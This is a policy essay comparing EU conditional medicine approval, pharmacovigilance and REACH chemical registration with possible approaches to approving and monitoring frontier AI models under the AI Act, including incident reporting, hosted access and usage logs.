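Approval under *exceptional circumstances* is for medicines on which companies cannot collect full data, because the disease is too rare or the necessary trial would be unethical. Imreplys, one of the two medicines EMA recommended for this route in 2025, treats people who have received dangerous doses of radiation, and researchers could not ethically irradiate volunteers to test it. The authorisation lasts five years, with a reassessment every year. Under the recitals of Regulation 507/2006, the difference between this route and conditional approval is whether the company will ever be able to assemble a full dossier.

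According to EMA, medicines given an *accelerated assessment* took 209 days in 2025 from the start of assessment to authorisation, against an average of 421 for the centralised procedure. Only three of the year's 104 recommendations followed an accelerated assessment. A company can combine it with conditional approval, but only three of the first 30 conditionally approved medicines had both.

PRIME, short for "priority medicines", starts much earlier, while the company is still planning its trials. EMA accepted 16 of the 56 medicines it considered for the scheme in 2025. PRIME status doesn't guarantee approval or a lower standard of evidence.

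EMA used *rolling review* for the COVID-19 vaccines. It began examining data on the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine in early October 2020, received the formal application at the end of November, and recommended approval on 21 December. The Commission granted a conditional authorisation the same day. The CHMP could finish in three weeks because it had already read much of the dossier. *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* notes that the review did not use accelerated assessment.

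### The record since 2006

The first conditional approval went to Sutent, a cancer drug, in July 2006. By the end of 2023 there had been 89, almost half of them in the previous four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. EMA recommended another eight in 2025, so the total is now around 100. Roughly half are cancer medicines.

How many conditional approvals become standard approvals, and how fast, depends on the medicines counted. *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, by Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, covers every conditional approval up to November 2022 except those for vaccines. The study of cancer medicines by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues covers a more recent group, up to March 2025.

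| Study | Medicines | Converted | Still conditional | Withdrawn while conditional | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, to June 2016 | 30 | 11 (37%) | 17 | 2 | 4.2 years to conversion |
| Manellari and colleagues, to November 2022 | 71 | 33 (46%) | 35 | 3 | 3.0 years to conversion |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, to March 2025 | 26 | 10 (38%) | 14 | 2 | 4.5 years to conversion or withdrawal |

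The medians in the first two rows cover only medicines that had already converted, so they leave out the slowest ones and understate how long conversion takes. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues used a survival analysis, which also accounts for medicines still waiting. Their figure of about four and a half years is the better guide to how long a new approval is likely to stay conditional, at least for a cancer drug.

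Much of that wait is planned. For the 26 cancer medicines, the median deadline for the last obligation was almost four years after approval, and for nine it was more than five. In the most extreme case, the thyroid cancer drug Caprelsa took more than ten years to convert because the company repeatedly postponed a study of patients without a particular mutation.

Manellari and colleagues also found that medicines with a large confirmatory trial under way at approval took 2.4 years on average to convert, compared with 3.3 years for medicines with none. However, a smaller share of the medicines with a trial under way had converted at all. Medicines whose large trials were already complete took longest, at 5.3 years, perhaps because the remaining questions were harder to answer.

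By EMA's own count, companies mostly meet their obligations on time, though the terms often change along the way. In its ten-year review, EMA reported that 69 of 83 obligations had kept their original scope and 59 their original deadline, and that companies had submitted only four of 57 completed sets of results more than a month late. That last figure slightly overstates punctuality, because a company that has obtained an extension is no longer late. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019), a cohort study of 26 medicines from the same decade, found changes to 27 of 69 obligations, or 39%. This rate looks higher than EMA's because the study counted changes of description and due date together, whereas EMA reported them separately. A change isn't always a bad sign. For example, one trial of the breast cancer drug Tyverb ended early because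 fewer patients than expected developed the brain metastases it was supposed to study.

Nearly all the main studies behind the 26 recent cancer approvals had a single arm, meaning every patient received the drug and there was no comparison group. The median study measured efficacy in about 100 people. All the studies used a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is supposed to predict longer or better life. European cancer specialists had rated 18 of these medicines on a standard scale of clinical benefit, and only three reached the level that counts as substantial.

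Conversion to a standard approval means that regulators have enough evidence to stop asking for more under this scheme, which doesn't necessarily mean that the drug prolongs life. Rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, obtained its standard approval in November 2022, although a confirmatory trial had found no overall survival advantage over chemotherapy.

Removals for lack of benefit are rare. None of the first 30 medicines had lost its approval for that reason by 2016, and Manellari and colleagues found one among 71 by late 2022. They take this as a sign that the CHMP judges incomplete data well, but it could also mean that authorities find it hard to withdraw a drug that patients already use. The American equivalent, accelerated approval, is older and has a higher rate of removal. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, a US cohort study, followed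 167 cancer uses approved since 1992. By August 2024, 61% had full approval and 19% had been withdrawn. The longer follow-up explains part of the difference, and the European count has been rising since 2022.

The approval statistics don't capture a second check by the national health systems, which pay for medicines and seem to be warier of thin evidence. Ardito, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Do conditional marketing authorisations actually accelerate patient access?*, matched 65 conditionally approved drugs with similar drugs that had standard approval. Reimbursement decisions took longer for the conditionally approved drugs in Italy (a median of 523 days against 455) and in Spain (691 against 534). In Germany reimbursement is automatic at launch. Patients in some countries therefore lose part of the time gained through conditional approval, though fewer of them take an unproven drug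 in the meantime.

### Two drugs that failed their confirmatory trials

Ocaliva treats primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The drug received conditional approval in December 2016 because it lowered two blood markers of liver damage. The company had to provide two further studies. The more important one, study 747-302, was to test whether patients on the drug did better.

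The trial compared Ocaliva with placebo by counting deaths, liver transplants and cases of liver failure. The European Medicines Agency's *Ocaliva* gives a hazard ratio of 1.01, meaning that these events occurred at practically the same rate in both groups. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.51, so the result was compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about half. Although the trial did not prove that Ocaliva was useless, the company had to confirm the benefit, and the CHMP concluded that it had failed to do so.

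(Conditional approval can itself damage a confirmatory trial. Patients who can get a drug on prescription have little reason to stay in a study that may be giving them placebo, and defenders of Ocaliva argued that this had distorted the result.)

Ocaliva's approval ended through a separate review requested by the Commission, not through the yearly renewals. The CHMP recommended revocation on 27 June 2024, and the Commission revoked the authorisation on 30 August. The manufacturer, Advanz Pharma, challenged the decision in court. On 4 September the President of the General Court suspended the revocation, which kept the drug available while the lawsuit was pending (Euronews, 2024). The President lifted the suspension on 26 November, and the revocation took effect again. Ocaliva had been on the market for almost eight years, including five months after the CHMP recommended revocation. Patients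 already taking it could still receive it through compassionate use programmes.

The case of Lartruvo, an antibody for a group of cancers called advanced soft tissue sarcoma, moved much faster. Doctors gave it together with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin. It received conditional approval in 2016, after one small randomised trial in which patients on the combination lived longer. The company had to deliver a larger, blinded trial by January 2020. That trial had started recruiting before the approval, and the company told EMA the preliminary outcome in January 2019. Among 509 patients, those given Lartruvo with doxorubicin lived no longer than those given placebo with doxorubicin. The CHMP recommended revocation in April 2019, three months later and less than three years after the approval.

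Both drugs had promising early evidence, and Lartruvo had shown a survival benefit, which is stronger evidence than a change in blood markers. The main difference was that Lartruvo's confirmatory trial was well advanced before patients could get the drug outside it, and the trial's result was hard to dispute.

The case of Translarna, the drug for muscle wasting whose CHMP opinion the Commission sent back, is closer to that of Ocaliva. Translarna kept a conditional approval from 2014 to 2025 and was renewed more than seven times. Manellari and colleagues suggest moving approvals that stay conditional for so long to the exceptional circumstances route, since the company has shown in practice that it can't produce the data. This would reduce paperwork, but it would also reward a company for not finishing its trial.

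A medicine that loses its conditional approval can later be approved again. Blenrep, for multiple myeloma, lost its conditional approval after a confirmatory trial failed to show that it delayed the disease's progression better than an existing treatment. New trials then tested it in combination with other drugs, and in 2025 EMA recommended it again, this time for a standard approval.

### What a conditional approval of an AI model would need

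The EU doesn't currently approve frontier models, so it has no approvals to make conditional. The closest equivalent is the Commission's power to make a provider's commitments binding, which applies only once a problem with a model has arisen. If legislators introduced approval, a conditional form would be attractive because evidence about a new model's safety is always incomplete at launch. An authority that could only approve or reject models would have to block useful ones or claim more certainty than it had.

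The *unmet need* criterion transfers worst to AI. A new chatbot usually enters a market with several adequate ones, so most models would fail the test if an authority read it strictly. Allowing models to qualify by offering a major advantage over existing products would favour the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. The test makes more sense when applied to a particular use. For example, a model that finds security flaws far better than its predecessors might meet a real need among people who maintain hospital software, and an authority could approve it for them before approving it for everyone.

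AI also differs morally from medicines in who bears the risk. A patient with advanced sarcoma who takes a conditionally approved drug bears most of the risk, has been told about it, and may have no better option. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are not its users and did not consent to the risk. The fourth criterion, that the benefit of immediate availability outweighs the risk from missing data, could still apply to AI, but the authority would be weighing one group's benefit against another group's danger. That judgment is more political than those the CHMP usually makes, and the *Meroni* case law would make it difficult to leave to an agency.

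Conditional approval for AI would need a substitute for the *confirmatory trial*. The main doubt about most conditional medicines is whether they work, whereas users quickly find out whether an AI model is useful, and the doubt is about rare and serious harm. Monitoring a model in use is a weak test for such harm. If an event has probability *p* per use, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* uses without an event one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The 26 cancer medicines had safety data on a median of about 411 patients, which would rule out a side effect only if it affected more than roughly one patient in 137. For a model, a million conversations without a catastrophe would still be compatible with 3,000 catastrophes in the next billion. Even this bound may be too low, because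 it assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, and a determined attacker may appear only once.

A better substitute would be an experiment designed to find the harm. Researchers could, for example, ask people without specialist training to plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, randomly assign them to use either the model or only a search engine, and measure how much the model helps. The authority would have to decide in advance which result would end the approval. It should also be wary of surrogates. Like Ocaliva's blood markers, a high rate of refusals on a standard set of harmful requests is easy to measure and plausibly connected to the outcome that matters, but it does not prove that the model is safe against serious attempts to misuse it.

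Yearly renewal would be too slow for frontier models, which companies often replace within a year. A process that took four and a half years to reach a conclusion would mostly produce findings about models that nobody uses any more. Reviews would have to happen every few months and whenever the provider made an important change, such as giving the model new tools or letting customers retrain it. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under the medicines rule, the product stays on sale. For a model with an unresolved question about catastrophic risk, an approval that expired unless the authority renewed it would be safer, though it would give a slow authority considerable power over the market.

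### Staged release, and weights that cannot be recalled

Some AI companies already do something similar voluntarily. In *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns more. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. The company published a small version in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between.

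Staged release differs from conditional approval in that the company decides what to study, how long each stage lasts and whether the findings are good enough, and it can skip a stage if a competitor launches first. An authority could turn staged release into a conditional approval by setting the evidence required for each stage. This might even work better than conditional approval does for medicines, because the number of users would stay small while the uncertainty was large. Conditional approval makes a drug available to every eligible patient in the EU at once, subject to reimbursement. National health systems slow the spread of weakly tested drugs, but AI has no equivalent.

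Conditional approval depends on being able to withdraw the product, which is impossible for some AI models. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, people copy them to their own machines. A revoked drug disappears because the factory stops making it and the remaining stock expires, but copies of weights don't expire, they cost almost nothing to reproduce, and many would be outside the EU. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the developer could delete its download page, but that would stop only some new users and hardly any existing ones. The authority would therefore be unable to enforce the most important condition of the approval after the first day.

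One answer is to limit conditional approval to *hosted* access, where the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. The provider could then monitor use, block accounts, repair faults and, if the authority revoked the approval, switch the model off. Publishing the weights would require full approval. Medicines regulators can similarly restrict a risky drug to a controlled access programme, as they did with lecanemab.

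This answers the objection reasonably well, but a model's weights can still leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Approval would therefore have to require strong security. Switching off a model also cannot undo what it has already produced, such as dangerous instructions or answers that somebody has used to train another model.

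The rule would also burden developers who publish weights because they have no hosting business, including many universities and small companies, and researchers who need weights to study how a model works. It would be easier to justify for the few models whose worst plausible misuse is catastrophic than for all general-purpose models. Even for those few, the rule would have less benefit if a developer outside the EU published the weights of a similarly capable model a few months later.

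Hosted models raise a legal difficulty too, because a provider could go to court as Advanz Pharma did. The General Court suspended Ocaliva's revocation within five days and kept the suspension in place for twelve weeks. Judges weigh the public interest in such decisions, and they would presumably be more reluctant to suspend a revocation for a model that might help cause a mass-casualty attack than for a drug that might not work. But the authority would have to explain the danger convincingly within days, perhaps using evidence it could not safely publish.

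## Monitoring medicines after approval

A clinical trial can miss a rare side effect because too few people take part. About 12,000 people received the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in the trials behind its approval, but its most notorious side effect turned out to affect roughly one person in 100,000. The EU therefore monitors every medicine after approval, whether the approval was standard or conditional, by collecting and assessing reports of harm. This work is called *pharmacovigilance*.

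PRAC, EMA's safety committee, has led the monitoring of approved medicines since 2012 and meets every month. Each member state appoints one member. The Commission adds six independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals.

### From a patient to the database

A doctor can report a suspected side effect without proving that the medicine caused it. A valid report needs only a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Suppose a man who takes clozapine, an antipsychotic, goes to hospital with appendicitis. Appendicitis is common, and he would probably never connect it with his tablets. But clozapine slows the gut, so his doctor might suspect a link and could report it.

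The doctor or the patient can send the report to the national medicines authority or to the company. Because the patient had to go to hospital, the reaction counts as *serious*, a category that also covers death, danger to life, lasting disability and birth defects. Whoever receives a report of a serious reaction has 15 days to forward it to EudraVigilance, EMA's EU-wide database. The limit for a non-serious reaction is 90 days.

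Each report uses codes from MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that "inflamed appendix" in a report from Dublin and its Polish equivalent in one from Kraków are recorded under the same term. Staff also have to look for duplicates, because a doctor, a patient, a company and a journal article may all describe the same case, which would then be counted four times. EMA checked about 203,000 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025.

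That figure comes from the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which also gives the volumes. EudraVigilance took in 1,765,581 reports on authorised medicines that year, slightly more than a third of them from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Follow-up information on an old case counts as a new report, so the number of patients is smaller. Patients in the area sent 113,300 of the reports, 11% fewer than in 2024. (The agency writes that non-serious reports fell by 5%, but its own table has them rising from 415,462 to 435,085.)

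### The reporting odds ratio

EMA and the national authorities can't read 1.8 million reports with equal care, so they use statistics to decide what to examine closely. They look for *signals*, which are pieces of information that suggest a medicine may cause a reaction, or a new aspect of a known reaction, and that deserve investigation. Software regularly compares how often each medicine's reports name a particular event with how often reports on other medicines name it. The usual measure is the *reporting odds ratio* (ROR).

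Take a drug with 200 reports, 20 of which name a certain event. Among 10,000 reports on all other drugs, 100 name it.

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The odds that a report on the drug names the event are 20/180, or about 0.111. For the other drugs they are 100/9,900, or about 0.0101. The reporting odds ratio is one divided by the other:

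ROR = (20/180) / (100/9,900) = 11

The event therefore makes up a much larger share of this drug's reports than of the others'. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/20 + 1/180 + 1/100 + 1/9,900) ≈ 0.256, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 6.7 to 18.2. EMA's usual criteria flag a combination for human attention if the lower end of this interval is above 1 and the database holds at least five cases, or three for medicines under additional monitoring.

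The ratio of 11 doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the formula doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. Twenty cases would be one in 100 users if 2,000 people took it and one in 100,000 if two million did, but the ratio would be 11 either way. The 20 reports out of 200 also don't mean that 10% of patients suffer the event, because the 200 reports cover only people who had something to report.

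A reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 11 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by 11, or even that it raises the risk at all. A heart drug attracts many reports of heart attacks because the people who take it already have heart disease. A newspaper story about a side effect can also prompt hundreds of reports that doctors would not otherwise have sent.

The ratio can also miss a real problem. Suppose a new vaccine adds 2,000 reports to the comparison group, 900 of them naming the same event. The other products now have 1,000 such reports out of 12,000, and the ROR for the drug falls to (20/180)/(1,000/11,000) ≈ 1.2, with a confidence interval that includes 1. Nothing about the drug has changed, but the software would no longer flag it. Statisticians call this *masking*, and EMA has studied how much of it was caused by the large number of COVID-19 reports.

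### From a signal to a decision

EMA screens reports of suspected side effects for centrally authorised medicines. For most other active substances, including clozapine, national authorities share the work, and one takes the lead for each substance. An assessor reads the flagged cases and asks how soon the event followed the first dose, whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug, and whether something else better explains the event.

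The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025 and closed 894 of them. About two thirds of the 1,201 came from EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific journals. The agency passed 33 to its safety committee, PRAC, and national authorities contributed another 27. Before a signal reaches the committee, the responsible rapporteur or lead member state has to confirm it, normally within 30 days.

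PRAC therefore assessed 60 signals, one for roughly every 29,000 reports received that year. In 26 cases, including clozapine and appendicitis, it recommended a change to the product information, the official text for doctors and patients. In 12 cases it found routine monitoring sufficient, and 21 assessments were still open at the end of the year. Many of the changes are modest, such as a warning that certain cancer drugs can cause skin reactions around tattoos.

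The remaining signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a *referral*. This is a formal EU-wide review that the Commission or a member state can start when a safety problem may require more than a new warning. PRAC can recommend temporary measures during the review, and at the end it can recommend restricting the medicine's use or suspending or revoking its authorisation. In May 2025 it told doctors to stop giving the chikungunya vaccine to people aged 65 and over. In July it lifted that restriction and advised giving the vaccine to people of any age only when their risk of infection was significant.

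PRAC's recommendations don't bind anyone by themselves. Who makes them binding depends on the medicine:

- If a review covers a centrally authorised medicine, PRAC's recommendation goes to the CHMP, which adopts an opinion, and the Commission then takes a binding decision.
- If it covers only nationally authorised medicines, the recommendation goes to a coordination group of the national authorities, known as the CMDh. If the group agrees unanimously, each country carries out the agreement. If it has only a majority, the Commission decides.

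For an ordinary label change, the company usually applies to amend its own authorisation, without a formal referral. In an urgent referral, PRAC has 60 days to make its recommendation, and the CHMP or the coordination group then has another 30. A member state that can't wait for the outcome may suspend the medicine on its own territory.

Companies can look for signals too, but this has produced very little. From 2018 until the EU ended the pilot scheme in 2025, some companies had to monitor EudraVigilance for their own products. According to the European Medicines Agency, they sent in 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. The low number doesn't prove that the companies made little effort, because the authorities were already searching the same database.

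### Plans, periodic reports and studies

PRAC does more than wait for reports. The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC statistics* (2025) tallies signals each month, along with risk management plans, periodic reports, safety studies and referrals.

A company submits a *risk management plan* with its application for approval. The plan lists known risks, suspected risks and groups of patients for whom data are missing, and explains what the company will do about each. For most medicines, a leaflet and ordinary reporting of side effects are enough. But valproate, an epilepsy drug, can severely harm an unborn child, so women who could become pregnant may take it only under a pregnancy prevention programme.

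In a *periodic safety update report*, a company re-examines a medicine's benefits and risks. Companies normally submit one every six months for the medicine's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that, though EMA can set a different schedule. Unlike an individual report, it must include an estimate of how many people have used the medicine, usually based on sales or prescriptions.

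A *post-authorisation safety study* can measure how often a harm occurs, which an ROR cannot. After an EU review in 2018, the companies that sell valproate had to study the children of fathers who took it. In health records from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, about 5 in 100 of these children had a neurodevelopmental disorder, compared with about 3 in 100 children whose fathers took one of two other epilepsy drugs. Flaws in the data left the link uncertain, but EMA recommended precautions for male patients in 2024. PRAC was still assessing the link at the end of 2025.

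### The AstraZeneca vaccine

The Commission granted AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine a conditional authorisation on 29 January 2021. On 7 March Austria stopped using one batch after a vaccinated nurse died of a severe clotting disorder. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and by 15 March Germany, France, Italy and Spain had done the same.

PRAC gave its first assessment on 18 March. About 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. There were 18 reported cases among them of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, and seven of clotting throughout the body. The committee compared these reports with the number expected in an unvaccinated population. Among people under 50, it expected about 1.35 brain-vein clots by chance within 14 days of vaccination, but doctors had reported 12.

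This comparison of observed and expected cases is stronger evidence than an ROR because it accounts for how many people had the vaccine. It was possible because governments were counting every dose and hospital records gave a background rate. PRAC called a causal link possible but unproven, recommended a warning, and concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

By 22 March EudraVigilance held 86 cases of unusual clots in the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. On 7 April PRAC concluded that clots combined with low blood platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect. By then the count had reached 222 cases among 34 million people. Early counts of a new side effect are nearly always too low, and here the rate rose from about 3.4 per million to 6.5, partly because doctors now knew what to look for.

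PRAC reached its conclusion 31 days after Austria's announcement and 68 days after approval, which is very fast. But national governments were faster and stricter. France and Germany had already limited the vaccine to older people, who faced a higher risk from COVID-19, and Denmark dropped it on 14 April. PRAC had found no clear risk factor such as age, and in any case its job was to assess the product, while each government decided whom to vaccinate.

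### Missing reports and slow decisions

The vaccine was an unusually favourable case because it was under worldwide scrutiny. Doctors don't report most side effects. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reported reactions with a more complete count of cases. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions.

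Under-reporting cancels out of the ROR when it affects all drugs equally. If doctors report one in 20 cases of an event whichever drug the patient took, the factor of 20 appears in both halves of the ratio. Selective reporting, however, biases the ROR. A doctor who sees appendicitis in a patient on a 50-year-old drug may not suspect the drug and so not report the case, which makes the ROR too low.

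Evidence on how quickly harmful medicines are withdrawn is less encouraging. A 2016 review by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson covered 462 medicines withdrawn from the market in at least one country because of side effects. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the delay had not consistently shortened over the decades. Benfluorex, a diabetes drug also used for slimming, stayed on sale in France until November 2009, although a first report of damaged heart valves had appeared in 1999.

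Most of these withdrawals came before PRAC existed, and some of the delay was reasonable, since a single report rarely proves anything. But the figures suggest that collecting reports is easier than deciding to withdraw a profitable product on evidence that never seems quite sufficient.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act also requires incident reporting. Article 55 imposes this duty for models with systemic risk, and Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. By July 2025, only China and the EU had mandated incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a mandate that September.

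In the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. The law firm complains that many of the terms are vague. The word "indirectly" is broad and could cover a radiologist who misses a tumour because a program marked the scan as clear.

Article 55 sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets deadlines for companies that have signed the Code.

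| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not a separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

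These are maximum periods, and the first report may be incomplete. Under the Code, the company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reported. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission assures companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

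Article 73 became applicable in August 2026 but has had little effect so far, because the rules that make a system high-risk start to apply only in December 2027, and for AI in regulated products in August 2028. Article 75(1a), which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added, sets a different route for some reports. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision will report to the Office, which must promptly forward the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company based in Ireland sells such a system and it injures somebody in Poland, the Office must tell the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) doesn't require it to tell the Polish one.

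One purpose of the reporting duty, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns. The law probably can't do this as well as pharmacovigilance does, because a drug company must pass on every suspicion it receives, however weak, while an AI provider reports only if the harm is serious and it has established that its product was involved or thinks this reasonably likely.

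The deadlines in Article 73 match those for medical devices, where the manufacturer also judges cause first. This screening keeps the number of reports manageable, but it leaves authorities without a large set of unfiltered suspicions in which they could find a connection that the company had missed. An ROR calculated from reports that companies had already judged credible would mean very little.

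Early practice under Article 55 of the AI Act has been rather informal. OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 that began in one of its own tests, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law may not require companies to report similar incidents in future. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). EMA does not need to ask drug companies how many reports of harm there have been, because it runs the database that holds them.

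### What a pharmacovigilance system for AI would need

Several authors want AI monitoring to borrow more from medicine. Gailmard, Spence and Ho of Stanford University write in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* that governments should make an adverse event system a top priority or risk "flying blind". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system that takes reports from users as well as developers, so that the government doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose.

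AI has no widely used equivalent of MedDRA. One company may file a conversation that encouraged self-harm under "mental health", another under "policy violation" and a third under "jailbreak", so nobody can add up the cases. *Algorithmovigilance* (Balendran et al., 2024) includes standard terms and a method for assessing causes among five principles it adapts from pharmacovigilance for AI in healthcare. The OECD has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, and the European Commission wants its own rules to be consistent with it, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page on the draft guidance. The framework is a start, but MedDRA has more than 20,000 preferred terms and people whose job is to apply them.

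There is also no count of the people exposed to each model. A provider knows how many people use its own chatbot, but it doesn't have to publish the number, and it may not know how many use products that other companies have built on its model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows how many people use it. Without this count, 50 reports about one model and five about another may show only that the first has more users.

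Trained reporters are probably the hardest thing to supply for AI. A doctor examines the patient, knows which drugs they take and has learned to suspect side effects. Someone who develops a delusion through talking to a chatbot may be the last to notice it. Fraud victims can't tell whether the fraudster used AI, let alone which model, and the fraudster, who does know, won't report it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes letting anyone who deals with an AI system report problems, and looking for patterns across the reports. This should work for harms that users can see, such as wrong answers about welfare benefits, but much less well for harms to third parties.

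Experience with AI in medical devices is a warning against simply adding AI to an existing system. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined US reports on about 950 devices and found the reporting system insufficient for judging their safety. Part of the difficulty may be that AI often fails gradually, so no single bad result looks like an event worth reporting. A model that did well at one hospital can do worse at another with different patients, and the decline can go unnoticed for months (Harvey 2026, *Sharp focus*).

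Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, told Bloomberg Government that a narrower system for critical incidents would be better than broad reporting, and that reports could expose companies to lawsuits (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). A representative of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, replied that companies that take part and learn from incidents can show a court that they acted carefully. Both may be right, since a report can help a careful company and hurt a careless one. But companies can't be sure in advance whether they will look careful, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

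### Usage logs

A drug company can't observe what happens inside the patients who take its medicine, but the provider of a hosted AI model can keep a record of every request and answer. The provider can therefore measure how often the model makes a particular mistake without relying on users to notice and report it. For example, if reviewers check a random sample of 200,000 conversations and find 40 in which the model recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, the estimated rate is one in 5,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 7,000 to one in 3,700.

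Logs also make it easier to establish a cause. For medicines, the most convincing test is often to give the patient the drug again and see whether the reaction returns, but doing so is rarely ethical. An AI provider can send a logged request a thousand times to both its current model and last month's version, then compare the answers. If only the new version gives the harmful answer, the update almost certainly caused it.

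A log records what a model said and did but not the consequences, so it may show that the model recommended a dangerous dose without showing whether anyone took it. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing, privacy law limits how long the provider may keep other logs, and a developer has no logs from a published model running on somebody else's computer. A good system would have to combine logs with reports from hospitals, police and users.

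Access is a more immediate problem, because the logs belong to the companies. In medicine, the authorities search EudraVigilance themselves, whereas the AI Office depends mainly on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations call on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, since the most demanding duties rest on self-declaration. The Commission already has the power to request information, so it could begin by asking each large provider for a monthly count of users and the results of a standard search of a random sample of logs.

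Even with full access, monitoring would still be a weak test for rare catastrophes, as it would be under a conditional approval. For these, an authority would have to rely on near misses, such as a user nearly getting a dangerous recipe before a safeguard stopped the conversation. The Code calls for data on near misses only where a company can reasonably connect them with a serious incident that has already happened.

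## Registering and evaluating chemicals under REACH

EMA can spend months on each new medicine because it deals with only about a hundred a year. There are tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, and companies were selling most of them long before the EU asked for safety data. Approving each one would have taken an authority decades. REACH, in force since 2007, instead makes companies collect data on their own chemicals and file it with ECHA as a condition of selling them (Article 5, "No data, no market"). ECHA examines part of the data afterwards.

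### Who must register, and with what data

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it. The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten importers that each bring in 900 kilograms of the same solvent don't have to register it, although nine tonnes reach the market. The exemption for polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, doesn't cover the smaller molecules they consist of. Companies can also get a temporary exemption for research and development. They sent 275 notifications for this exemption in 2025, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

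The amount of data a company must file depends on the tonnage of the chemical. *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* explains that the requirements are cumulative, so a company in a higher tonnage band must also file everything the lower bands require.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data that the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, a bacterial test for genetic damage, acute toxicity, short-term effects on water fleas and algae |
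| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a first screening for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study, a study of harm to unborn animals, long-term toxicity to aquatic life, build-up in living things |
| 1,000 or more | A reproduction study that follows the offspring, a study of harm to the unborn in a second species, and sometimes a cancer study |

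(For some older substances in the lowest band that show no sign of being hazardous, the physical and chemical properties are enough.)

The chemical safety report covers use as well as hazard. The company must describe how people and the environment are exposed to the substance in each use and show that it can control the risks, as *Chemical Reaction* explained shortly after REACH began. To do this, the company depends on its customers for information about how they use the chemical.

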